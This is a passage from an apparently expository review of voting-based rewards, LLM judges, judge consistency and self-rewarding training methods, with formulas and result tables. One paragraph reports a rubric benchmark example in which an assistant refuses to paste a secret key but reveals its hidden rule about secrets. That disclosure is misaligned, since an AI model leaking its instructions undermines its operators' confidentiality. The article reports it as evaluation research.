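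On MATH-500, 20 steps of training with the majority vote as the reward raised single-response accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points for training on true answers. The two methods differed more in the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with training on votes and to 84.5% with training on true answers.

Training on the majority vote still corrected some of the model's most common answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, and 13 of these (20%) had a correct majority by step 20, compared with 7% when Wilson and colleagues just split the samples in two and compared the halves. The model hadn't trained on the MATH-500 problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

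Votes also have to come from the current model. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled the step-20 responses with the original model's majority answers, the labels were nearly as accurate (33% against 35%) but produced only 63% of the gold update.

The theory explains single updates better than whole runs. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap in voted accuracy, so misdirection within each batch can't explain it. Errors from successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction and accumulated faster than random errors would. Training lasted only 26 steps, and the model's outputs began to change sharply after step 15 in ways that Wilson and colleagues don't analyse.

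### When an early lead becomes permanent

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) ask which answer a model will settle on when it trains repeatedly on the same question. They simplify the problem by using multiple-choice questions with ten options, which the model answers with a single letter and no written reasoning. The probability of each answer then depends only on the model's scores for the ten letters.

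Suppose $G$ samples give $N_a$ votes to answer $a$, and the winner gets $M$ votes. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the push on the score of answer $a$ is

$$\xi_a=\frac{N_a}{G}\left(\mathbf 1[a\text{ wins}]-\frac MG\right),$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. In a vote of five to three, the winner's push is 0.234 and the loser's is −0.234. If each answer's score moves separately, the gap between them widens by 0.469 times the step size $\eta$.

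Training tends to widen an existing gap, but the random vote counts can reverse a small one. Hwang and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the runner-up eventually wins with probability

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt\eta}\right).$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the scores, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For example, with three answers whose probabilities are 42%, 38% and 20%, and eight samples per vote, the initial gap is ln(42/38) = 0.10 and $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.46. The runner-up then wins about 25% of the time with a step size of 0.1, but only about 1.5% of the time with a step size of 0.01, because many small steps average out the noise before it can change which answer leads. Convergence on the initial favourite is certain only in the limit of very small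 steps.

In a real network, the answers share weights, so pushing C down can also move A and B. Hwang and colleagues call this *spillover*. They calculate it from a matrix, the kernel, that records how strongly a push on each answer's score moves the others. The corrected formula is

$$P_{\text{lin}}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0+B_K}{\bar\sigma_K\sqrt\eta}\right),$$

where $B_K$ is the total effect of spillover on the gap and $\bar\sigma_K$ is the noise constant for that kernel. If falling support for a third answer drags the leader down more than the runner-up, $B_K$ is negative. In one of their constructed examples, with 20% of the probability on the third answer, $B_K$ is −0.083. For the 42/38/20 question and a step size of 0.01, that raises the runner-up's chance from 1.5% to about 36%.

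The formula assumes that the kernel does not change during training and that no third answer overtakes the two leading answers. Hwang and colleagues check the second condition in advance and use a simulation when it does not hold.

### Predicting the winner before training

Hwang and colleagues selected 500 MMLU-Pro questions for each of three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They measured each question's kernel, used it to simulate the race 2,000 times, and fixed the predictions before training began. They then trained until one letter reached a probability of 95%. In a follow-up, they continued training to step 300 on 1,792 questions that had reached this point, and no other answer took the lead.

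They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In the main test, 2,002 runs of the smaller Qwen model, the simulation scored 0.149, compared with 0.224 for a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes using the gap and two other features of the starting probabilities. The simulation also did better with the other two models and under different training methods. The formula without spillover predicted very poorly and fit the results only with a step size 12 to 40 times too large. $P_{\text{lin}}$ did almost as well as the simulation.

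The simulation ranked questions by risk better than it estimated exact probabilities. It was somewhat overconfident for the smaller models and underconfident for the 7-billion-parameter one, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim it is calibrated.

A wrong leading answer was harder to displace when each vote used more samples. On questions where the smaller Qwen model's leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right, the runner-up won in 19% of runs with four samples per vote and 12% with 32. But the noise in small votes can also replace a correct leading answer with a wrong runner-up, so this result doesn't justify using them everywhere.

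### Whether the two analyses are compatible

A batch can move the weights in the right direction overall even if the majority answers to some of its questions stay wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, 53 of the 66 wrong majority answers were still wrong after 20 steps. Their result concerns the combined update, while Hwang and colleagues predict what happens to each question, so both can be right.

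Both analyses also find that a question's own update has less influence on its outcome when the model trains on other questions at the same time. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a question's own update supplied 80% of the push on its gap in sets of two questions and 8% in sets of 64. The initial leader won 83% of the time when the model trained on each question separately, but 68% in sets of 64. Wilson and colleagues report that a question's own update contributed only 0.2% to 0.8% with 64 questions, but they measured the change in the model's whole output rather than in the gap.

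Influence from other questions helps only if it favours correct answers. The problems in Wilson and colleagues' experiment have free-form answers, so answering 26 to one has little connection with answering 7 to another. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, every question uses the same ten answer letters. Questions that settle early push the others towards their own winning answers, and the winning answers in a set agreed with one another more than they did in separate runs. On Wilson and colleagues' account, a larger batch can't remove this kind of shared error.

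The experiments also differ in how often the model returns to a question. Wilson and colleagues' 26 steps used at most 6,656 of about 29,000 available problems, so the model had no need to repeat any. Hwang and colleagues trained on the same questions until the model had settled. TTRL on AIME 2024 has free-form answers, like Wilson and colleagues' experiment, but repeats its questions, like Hwang and colleagues', making 80 passes over only 30 problems. Wilson and colleagues also measured that the direction questions share begins to outweigh what is specific to each at a batch size of roughly 37 to 66, which is more than TTRL's 30 problems. Their evidence that errors cancel therefore doesn't explain TTRL's best-known result, and Hwang and colleagues' work doesn't settle what happens with long reasoning and free-form answers.

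## Repeated verdicts from model judges against human preferences

A majority reward needs final answers that match exactly. For open-ended responses such as essays, developers often ask a model judge which response people would prefer. Researchers combine these verdicts much as they combine answers, by averaging repeated scores, taking the majority of several verdicts, or pooling verdicts from different judges. They measure success by how close the combined result comes to a human label.

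Averaging reduces a judge's random error but not its bias, as with the scale that reads two kilograms heavy. Suppose people would give response $i$ an average score of $H_i$, and the judge's score in run $r$ is

$$J_{ir}=H_i+b_i+e_{ir}.$$

The bias $b_i$ is the same in every run, for instance because the judge likes long responses. The random error $e_{ir}$ changes from run to run and averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the runs are independent, the average of $k$ runs has an expected squared error of

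$$b_i^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

If the bias and the standard deviation are both 10 points, the mean squared error is 200 for one run, 120 for the average of five and 101 for the average of a hundred. Its square root, the typical error, falls from 14.1 points to 11.0 and then to 10.05, and it can never fall below 10, however many runs are averaged.

### The most likely score and the average score

One run can be enough to show how much a judge's scores would vary across repeated runs. Just before the judge writes a score from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each number, and a program with access to those probabilities can read them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two ways of turning them into a single score. The *mode* is the most probable score, which greedy decoding returns. The *mean* is the average of the possible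 scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a judge gives response A a 7 with 60% probability and a 3 with 40%, and gives response B a 6 with 55% and an 8 with 45%. A wins if we compare the modes (7 against 6), but B wins if we compare the means (5.4 against 6.9). The mode leaves out the 40% chance that the judge gives A a poor score of 3.

Repeated sampling can reproduce either verdict, depending on how the samples are combined. Taking the most common of many scores for each response would give A a 7 and B a 6, so A would win. Averaging the scores would favour B. Repeatedly drawing one score for each response and counting which is higher would also favour B, because A scores higher only when it gets a 7 and B gets a 6, which happens in 33% of draws.

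Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three open-weight judges on two sets of paired responses. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, each with a label for the preferred response. In MT-Bench, several people compared many of the pairs, and the accuracy figures cover only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which they all agreed. A judge earned one point for picking the preferred response and half a point for a tie.

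The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, where a case is one combination of judge, prompt and test category. The table gives the percent accuracy of the mode, then the mean, when the judge scored each response separately and wrote no reasoning.

| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 → 88.0 | 80.5 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 → 79.3 | 71.9 → 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 → 72.1 | 66.2 → 74.0 |
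| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 → 75.2 | 73.5 → 81.6 |

Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found the same tendency with newer open-weight judges. On tasks including summaries, dialogue and translation, probability-weighted average scores usually correlated better with human ratings than the most probable scores did. Each of the five score ranges they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, performed best for at least one judge and dataset.

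### Why the mean does better

Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. With the mode, Llama-3.1-8B gave both responses the same score in 35% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean was right 69% of the time. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking these ties adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.5), or 6.7 percentage points, of the mean's 7.1-point gain. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 of 4.0 points. Cases in which the two rules pick opposite winners, like the 7-against-6 example, therefore matter much less than cases in which the most likely score is the same for both responses, such as 8, but the judge's probabilities slightly favour one of them.

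A finer scale doesn't solve this for the mode. When the judges scored from 1 to 99, Llama's modes still tied on 24% of pairs, and its accuracy was 72.0%. Rounding the mean to a whole number on the same scale gave 78.5% accuracy, so a user who needs whole-number scores can keep most of the benefit of using the mean.

The count of 92 out of 120 overstates how often the mean itself was responsible. In 40 of the cases, the judge compared the two responses side by side, once in each order because judges tend to favour a position. Wang, Zhang and Choi computed the mode by taking a verdict from each order and then combining the two, but for the mean they averaged the probabilities across the orders first. They point out that with two possible verdicts, the mode and the mean always agree if both use the averaged probabilities. These 40 cases therefore compare two ways of handling position bias.

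The choice between those two ways makes a large difference. Suppose the judge prefers A with a probability of 90% in one order and 40% after the swap. The two separate verdicts, one for A and one for B, produce a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 65%, so A wins. When Llama could also declare a tie, averaging first raised the accuracy of its most likely verdict from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench.

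Some consistent errors, such as position bias, can be corrected. Asking a judge about the same pair in the same order a hundred times would preserve the bias, but swapping the order makes it favor the other answer, so combining verdicts from both orders can offset it. This correction requires knowing what the bias responds to, and there is no equally simple swap for a judge that overrates confident prose.

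The mean also described divided human opinion better than the mode did. For all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs, Wang, Zhang and Choi compared a graded verdict with the average of the human votes. Using the mean instead of the mode reduced the mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama. A judge that can express a slight preference has an obvious advantage here over one that can only name a winner or a tie. The result doesn't show that a 60/40 split in the judge's probabilities corresponds to a 60/40 split among people.

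In another test, GPT-4o ranked whole lists of responses. The mode and the mean were about equally accurate, and the mean again had lower squared error.

### Written reasoning makes a judge more certain

Many evaluation prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrowed the distribution of scores in every setting they measured. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The mean of such a narrow distribution is close to the mode, so it adds little information.

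The effect on accuracy depended on the task. The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench, using the mean.

| Judge | Scoring, with reasoning | Scoring, without | Choosing, with reasoning | Choosing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

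All four judges scored single responses better without reasoning, but the three smaller ones needed reasoning to choose between two responses. Without it, Prometheus fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses is harder than scoring one, so for a small model the help from reasoning outweighs the information lost from the distribution. They recommend having small judges score responses one at a time, without reasoning, and having strong judges such as GPT-4o compare them directly.

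These results don't settle whether sampling many reasoned verdicts would help. If $z$ is a reasoning path, the judge's overall probability of giving the score $s$ is

$$P(s)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(s\mid z).$$

Reading the score probabilities after one reasoning path $z$ gives only $P(s\mid z)$. Suppose half of a judge's paths identify a factual error and end in a 3, and the other half miss it and end in a 7. After any single path, nearly all the probability would fall on one score. Only sampling several paths would reveal the disagreement and bring the average to 5. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one greedy path for each verdict, and they note that they didn't test combining many reasoning runs. Part of the certainty they measured may come from using a single path, and repeated sampling could correct for that.

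### Voting by judges that reason

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tests judges that do sample whole paths. Each judge reads a question and two responses, reasons at length, and picks a winner. Reinforcement learning on about 420,000 labelled pairs rewarded the judges for picking the preferred response and penalised them for picking the other. For a vote, the judge compares the same pair several times, and the response it picks more often wins. The table gives accuracy in percent for a single verdict and then for a vote.

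| Test | Votes | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 82.2 → 84.8 | 91.2 → 91.9 |
| PandaLM | 16 | 72.9 → 75.9 | 78.8 → 80.2 |
| Choosing the best of 32 answers | 5 | 66.8 → 68.2 | 77.4 → 79.7 |
| Telling a correct answer from a wrong one | 5 | 70.3 → 72.4 | 80.7 → 81.7 |

Voting helped in every test, but by at most three points. PandaLM is the best evidence about preference, because people labelled its pairs for qualities such as clarity and formality. The last two tests use mathematics and science questions with known answers. A knockout tournament among 32 answers takes 31 comparisons, so five votes on each means running the judge 155 times for one question.

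Reasoning judges did better on some tasks and worse on others than judges that had the same training data but gave their verdicts directly. In RewardBench's reasoning category, which includes mathematics and code, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 98.3% with reasoning and 90.9% without. On the difficult chat pairs, it scored 81.1% with reasoning and 85.1% without. The smaller judge scored almost five points lower on safety questions with reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that explaining before the verdict often made scoring less accurate. Working through a response step by step can expose a mistake in a proof, but there may be no similar mistake to find when one reply is simply more pleasant to read.

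*Reward Reasoning Model* also gives results for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a general-purpose reward model that DeepSeek developed in 2025. With 32 votes, it told correct answers from wrong ones 63.6% of the time, or 65.0% with an additional model, MetaRM. Without a single-verdict score on the same test, we can't tell how much the voting helped. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 70.3% with one verdict, so 32 votes didn't make up for DeepSeek-GRM-27B being a weaker judge.

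### Three to five votes on a rubric

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how many votes are worth collecting. A rubric breaks a broad judgment into specific requirements, such as citing sources in the right format. Each of the 2,458 items in their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains one requirement and either a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens, or a record of an AI agent's work on a piece of software, averaging about 49,000. The judge decides whether the output meets the requirement.

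Six models judged a fifth of the benchmark repeatedly, and each model's verdicts were combined by vote. Voting improved accuracy on both kinds of output, but more on the software records, where single verdicts were less stable. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes, and accuracy barely changed after that. Peng and colleagues recommend starting in that range, because extra votes can't correct errors that a judge makes consistently.

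In one example from their error analysis, the requirement is that an AI assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asks it to paste a secret key, it refuses but says its instructions strictly forbid exposing secrets. The judge passes the assistant because it protected the key, although it revealed the rule. More generally, judges accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory when it checked software records.

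The recommendation applies to preferences only by analogy. Peng and colleagues' benchmark measures whether a judge can establish a fact about a long document. They removed requirements that called for subjective judgment, and two independent groups of human annotators agreed on 90.4% of the labels. The curve should also flatten for preferences, because the flattening follows from the arithmetic of averaging, but the level at which it flattens depends on the judge's bias.

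### Judges that disagree with themselves

Voting has something to fix only if verdicts vary, and some judges vary a great deal. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times with the same prompts and settings. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

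$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Like Cohen's kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one verdict is much more common than the others. Two raters who each say "good" 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items even if they chose at random, so an observed agreement of 90% gives an alpha slightly below zero. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.8.

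No judge reached that level on either test in the table. In SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, and in MT-Bench, it decides which of two conversations is better. The last three columns give percent accuracy on SummaC, adjusted so that both labels count equally.

| Judge | Alpha, MT-Bench | Alpha, SummaC | One run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
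| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.51 | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Qwen3, the most consistent judge, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised every judge's accuracy on SummaC. It helped Qwen3 least, as expected if voting removes only random error. SummaC's labels record whether a summary is faithful to its source, so this is another gain in correctness rather than in agreement with human preferences.

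Switching sampling off makes a judge perfectly repeatable, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average run. That drop is no larger than each judge's standard deviation between runs, so it is weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that switching sampling off hurts accuracy. Switching sampling off does clearly remove the chance to take a majority, which added 1.2 to 2.5 points.

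Among these three judges, the more repeatable ones also agreed with people more. On MT-Bench, they matched the human majority 55.6%, 66.8% and 71.9% of the time, in the order of the table, while people matched it 82.7% of the time. A judge that keeps changing its verdict can't reliably match a fixed label, so low repeatability is a useful warning, but high repeatability is much weaker evidence that a judge agrees with people.

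### Two repeatable judges that disagreed with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, studied two open-weight judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose repeated ratings hardly varied. An instruction-tuned GPT-2 gave three answers to each of 100 questions covering facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people rated each of the 300 responses from 0 to 100. The judges then rated every response three times on the same scale, using a written rubric.

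| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human rating | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus human rating | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Random error was a fraction of a point, while the judges were off by about 19 and 28 points on average. Averaging a thousand runs would have barely changed those gaps. Some of the bias comes from scoring too high overall, and subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would remove that part. But subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so Llama's correlation would still be 0.275. The rest of the bias varies between responses, and correcting it requires knowing which responses the judge overrates.

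The judges matched human ratings better where a response could be right or wrong. On factual questions, their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 and 0.68, compared with 0.16 and 0.13 on writing. Mathematics was an exception for Llama, with a correlation of 0.03. These figures are rough because each category has only 60 responses.

The study is small, and its design limits what it can show about judges in general. The responses came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and half were at most 77 characters long. A judge that can't rank poor, short answers might rank the output of modern models well, or might do worse on it. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, and a setting close to zero would make exact repeats almost automatic. The two judges' correlations have overlapping confidence intervals (0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49), so the data don't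 establish that Llama, the more repeatable judge, was less accurate.

The human ratings are unusual too, because people rarely agree so closely about the quality of writing. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, and no pair fell below 0.939. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha of only 0.478 between human raters. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large. Perhaps GPT-2's responses were easy to rate because they were either plainly acceptable or plainly nonsense. If so, it is surprising that both judges had so much trouble. Tiwari argues that disagreement among annotators can't explain the judges' low correlations. That follows if the nine people worked independently, as the paper describes.

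Despite these doubts, one example is enough to show that a highly repeatable judge can be a poor guide to what people think.

### Pooling different judges

Tiwari's two judges correlated with each other at 0.53, more than either did with people. That suggests they shared some of their bias, and using a second judge removes only the part that the judges don't share. If $n$ judges have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

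$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's errors across responses, so it includes bias that changes from response to response. Models share errors when judging, as they do when answering multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of six open-weight judges. Averaging six such judges would reduce the typical error by about 10%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by only 12%. Averaging six judges with independent errors would reduce it by 59%.

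Pooling the six judges' score distributions with equal weights gave an average correlation with human ratings of 0.304, compared with 0.341 for the strongest single judge on each test. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the pool, because nobody knows in advance which judge will be strongest. JudgeMoE, a small model that learned from human ratings how much to trust each judge on each item, reached 0.383. Weak judges still reduced its performance. On one translation test, keeping only two of the six judges and retraining raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.16.

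How many errors models share depends on the task. Peng and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared, on average, only 16% of their errors when checking research reports and 21% when checking software records. One model was too strict where another was too lenient. Pooling verdicts from different models could help considerably in such a case, but Peng and colleagues only tested votes by one model at a time.

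In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a pool directly against human preferences. They inserted an advertisement at the start of a chatbot's answer, early in the text, late in the text or at the end. For each pair of versions, annotators answered six questions, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall, by choosing A, B or a tie. Each comparison appeared once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once with it unlabelled. The benchmark has 258 conversations and 18,576 human judgments.

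Eight leading models judged the same comparisons without special training. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, with DPO on part of the human judgments and tested it on conversations left out of its training. The table shows the share of human choices that each judge matched.

| Judge | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Eight leading models, range | 44.0–48.1% | 46.2–50.3% |
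| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

A majority vote of the eight models was still significantly less accurate than the trained Qwen3-8B (p = 0.0037 with labels and 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ without).

The models' errors were partly erratic. Swapping the order of the two versions changed the verdict in 31% of comparisons on average, and in 24% for the most consistent model. Averaging over both orders could reduce that error. But the models also had a common preference that the annotators didn't fully share. People liked unlabelled advertisements best late in the text and labelled ones best at the end. Seven of the eight models preferred the end in both conditions, and the eighth, Mistral Large 3, preferred it only for labelled advertisements. Ai, Liu and colleagues summarise the comparisons as shares of preference that add up to 1 across the four places.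 For unlabelled advertisements, people gave the end 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.69. Because nearly all the models favour the end, a vote among them would favour it too.

Shared bias may not account for the whole gap between the pool and the trained judge. The number of judgments implies one for each comparison and question, so every label is one person's choice, and no judge could match all of them. The twelve annotators were students and researchers, and training on their choices could teach a model how often they declare a tie as well as where they prefer advertisements. The untrained models had instructions to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain or the difference was minor. Counting only the comparisons where the annotator picked a winner would help separate disagreement about ad placement from differences in how readily the judges and annotators declare a tie.

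## Making a model's own preference judgments agree before training on them

Developers can also train a model on the verdicts of a model judge, which can be the same model that wrote the responses. These verdicts determine what the model learns to prefer, so several research groups have tried to remove contradictions from them before training.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced a training loop with one model in both roles. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, and trained it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score responses that people had already ranked, and kept the evaluations that put them in the same order. Each round of the loop then had four steps:

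1. Generate new prompts.
2. Have the model write four responses to each prompt.
3. Have the model score each response from 0 to 5 three times, and average the scores.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and train the model on the pairs with DPO.

Two rounds raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions. GPT-4 picked the winners. The responses also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that length is known to correlate with estimated quality. They compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each, and also found that later rounds did better. But they could still see how long each response was, and as the method's developers they may not have the same preferences as its users.

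The evidence about the model as a judge is better, because its judgments were tested against human rankings. Before the model trained on any judging examples, it ordered 65.1% of pairs as people did. Training on those examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from examples that had been filtered using human rankings.

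*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of the loop in which the model writes no verdict and a response's reward is its log probability under the model. This reward is highest for responses the model was already likely to write, so it adds no information about what people prefer.

### Two reward signals that disagreed half the time

A model trained with DPO has a second way to rank responses. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to a reference model, so the size of that rise can serve as a reward. Under this *implicit reward model*, $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ with probability $P=1/(1+e^{-h})$, where $h$ is the quantity in the DPO loss with $y_1$ as the preferred response and $y_2$ as the rejected one.

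If training has raised the log probability of $y_1$ by 20 and that of $y_2$ by 5, then with $\beta=0.1$, $h$ is 1.5 and $P$ is 82%.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared this signal with the model's written verdicts. They ran the self-rewarding loop for three rounds on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The two signals disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, including pairs the model had just trained on.

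A judge that guesses would produce this much disagreement, because it will disagree with any other signal half the time, however accurate that signal is. Zhou and colleagues also tested the judge on RewardBench, and it was right only about 50% of the time. The disagreement may therefore mean only that this small model couldn't judge.

### Training the signals to agree

Their method, *self-consistent internal rewards* (SCIR), changes the training in two ways. First, it adds a penalty for disagreement. Let $Q$ be the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$, averaged over two prompt wordings and both orders of the responses. If the implicit model gives either response a probability above 0.7, the method treats $P$ as fixed and trains the judge to reduce

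$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q)=-Q\ln P-(1-Q)\ln(1-P).$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. The second term, the entropy of $Q$, is largest when the judge is undecided, and including it keeps the two signals from both settling at 50% for every pair. When the judge is the more confident signal, the same penalty trains the implicit model. Second, the method applies DPO only to pairs where both signals currently favor the same response.

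The penalty favours certainty as well as agreement. If $P$ is 0.9 and $Q$ is 0.4, the penalty is 1.42. It falls to 0.33 if $Q$ rises to 0.9, but to 0.11 if $Q$ rises to 1, so training pushes the judge past the implicit model's estimate towards certainty. Suppose 75% of people prefer $y_1$ and the implicit model correctly gives it 75%. This estimate passes the threshold, so training pushes both signals towards 100% and loses the information that a quarter of people disagree.

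Keeping only the pairs on which the signals agree can produce better labels when the signals' errors are independent. If one signal is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. If the first signal is right only 50% of the time, they are right on 70% of the pairs they agree on, the same accuracy as the second signal alone. Training the signals to agree also makes their errors less independent, so later agreement may be weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

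### Higher win rates from a model judge

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds of 4,000 prompts each. The table gives the percentage win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Source of preference labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdicts | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Implicit reward model | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
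| External reward model | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| SCIR | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |

SCIR raised the adjusted win rate of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 22.1% to 35.0%. Training on the model's own verdicts raised the unadjusted win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the adjusted one only from 23.5% to 24.0%, so nearly all of that gain came from longer responses.

When the third round was repeated with parts of the method removed, win rates rose by 4.2 points without the penalty and 3.9 without the selection of pairs, compared with 6.4 for the full method. The version without the penalty started from a model that had already trained with it for two rounds, so this test probably understates the penalty's effect.

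A version of GPT-4 Turbo picked the winners on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o scored a second test, MT-Bench, on which SCIR also did best. These results show that the two models preferred SCIR's responses, but they don't establish that people would. Model judges can share preferences that people don't have, as the eight judges of chatbot advertisements did. SCIR barely changed scores on the two tests with answer keys. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, went from 36.6% to 36.5%.

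The RewardBench results are closer to evidence about preferences because the labels don't come from the judge that scored the outcome. Labels were more accurate on pairs where the two signals agreed than labels from either signal alone. But Zhou and colleagues left out pairs for which a method gave no valid label, so the methods' accuracies were measured on different pairs. They also didn't ask people to compare the trained models' responses.

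### Preference cycles

A single judge's verdicts can also contradict each other. If a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, its verdicts form a preference cycle, and no ranking of the responses fits all three verdicts.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among four responses to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. They report cycles in 5–9% of these evaluations, including 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time, because 40 of the 64 possible sets of six verdicts contain one.

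In the three-response cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), each response has one win and one loss. If the reward is a response's win rate, all three get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Dropping one verdict breaks the tie, but the ranking depends on which one is dropped. Dropping "C over A" gives A, B, C, dropping "A over B" gives B, C, A, and dropping "B over C" gives C, A, B. The three verdicts contain no information about which one is the mistake.

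A fourth response, D, can supply that information. Suppose A and B both beat D, and D beats C. "C over A" now contradicts two chains of verdicts, one in which A beat B and B beat C, and another in which A beat D and D beat C. Dropping "C over A" is the only way to remove every cycle by discarding a single verdict. The table shows each response's wins minus losses before and after dropping it.

| Response | All six verdicts | Without "C over A" |
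|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −2 |

Liu and colleagues call this method *topological consensus rewards* (TCR). It builds a graph with responses as points and verdicts as arrows between them, then uses a fast approximation to find the largest set of arrows without a cycle. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the arrows kept.

### How much the graph added

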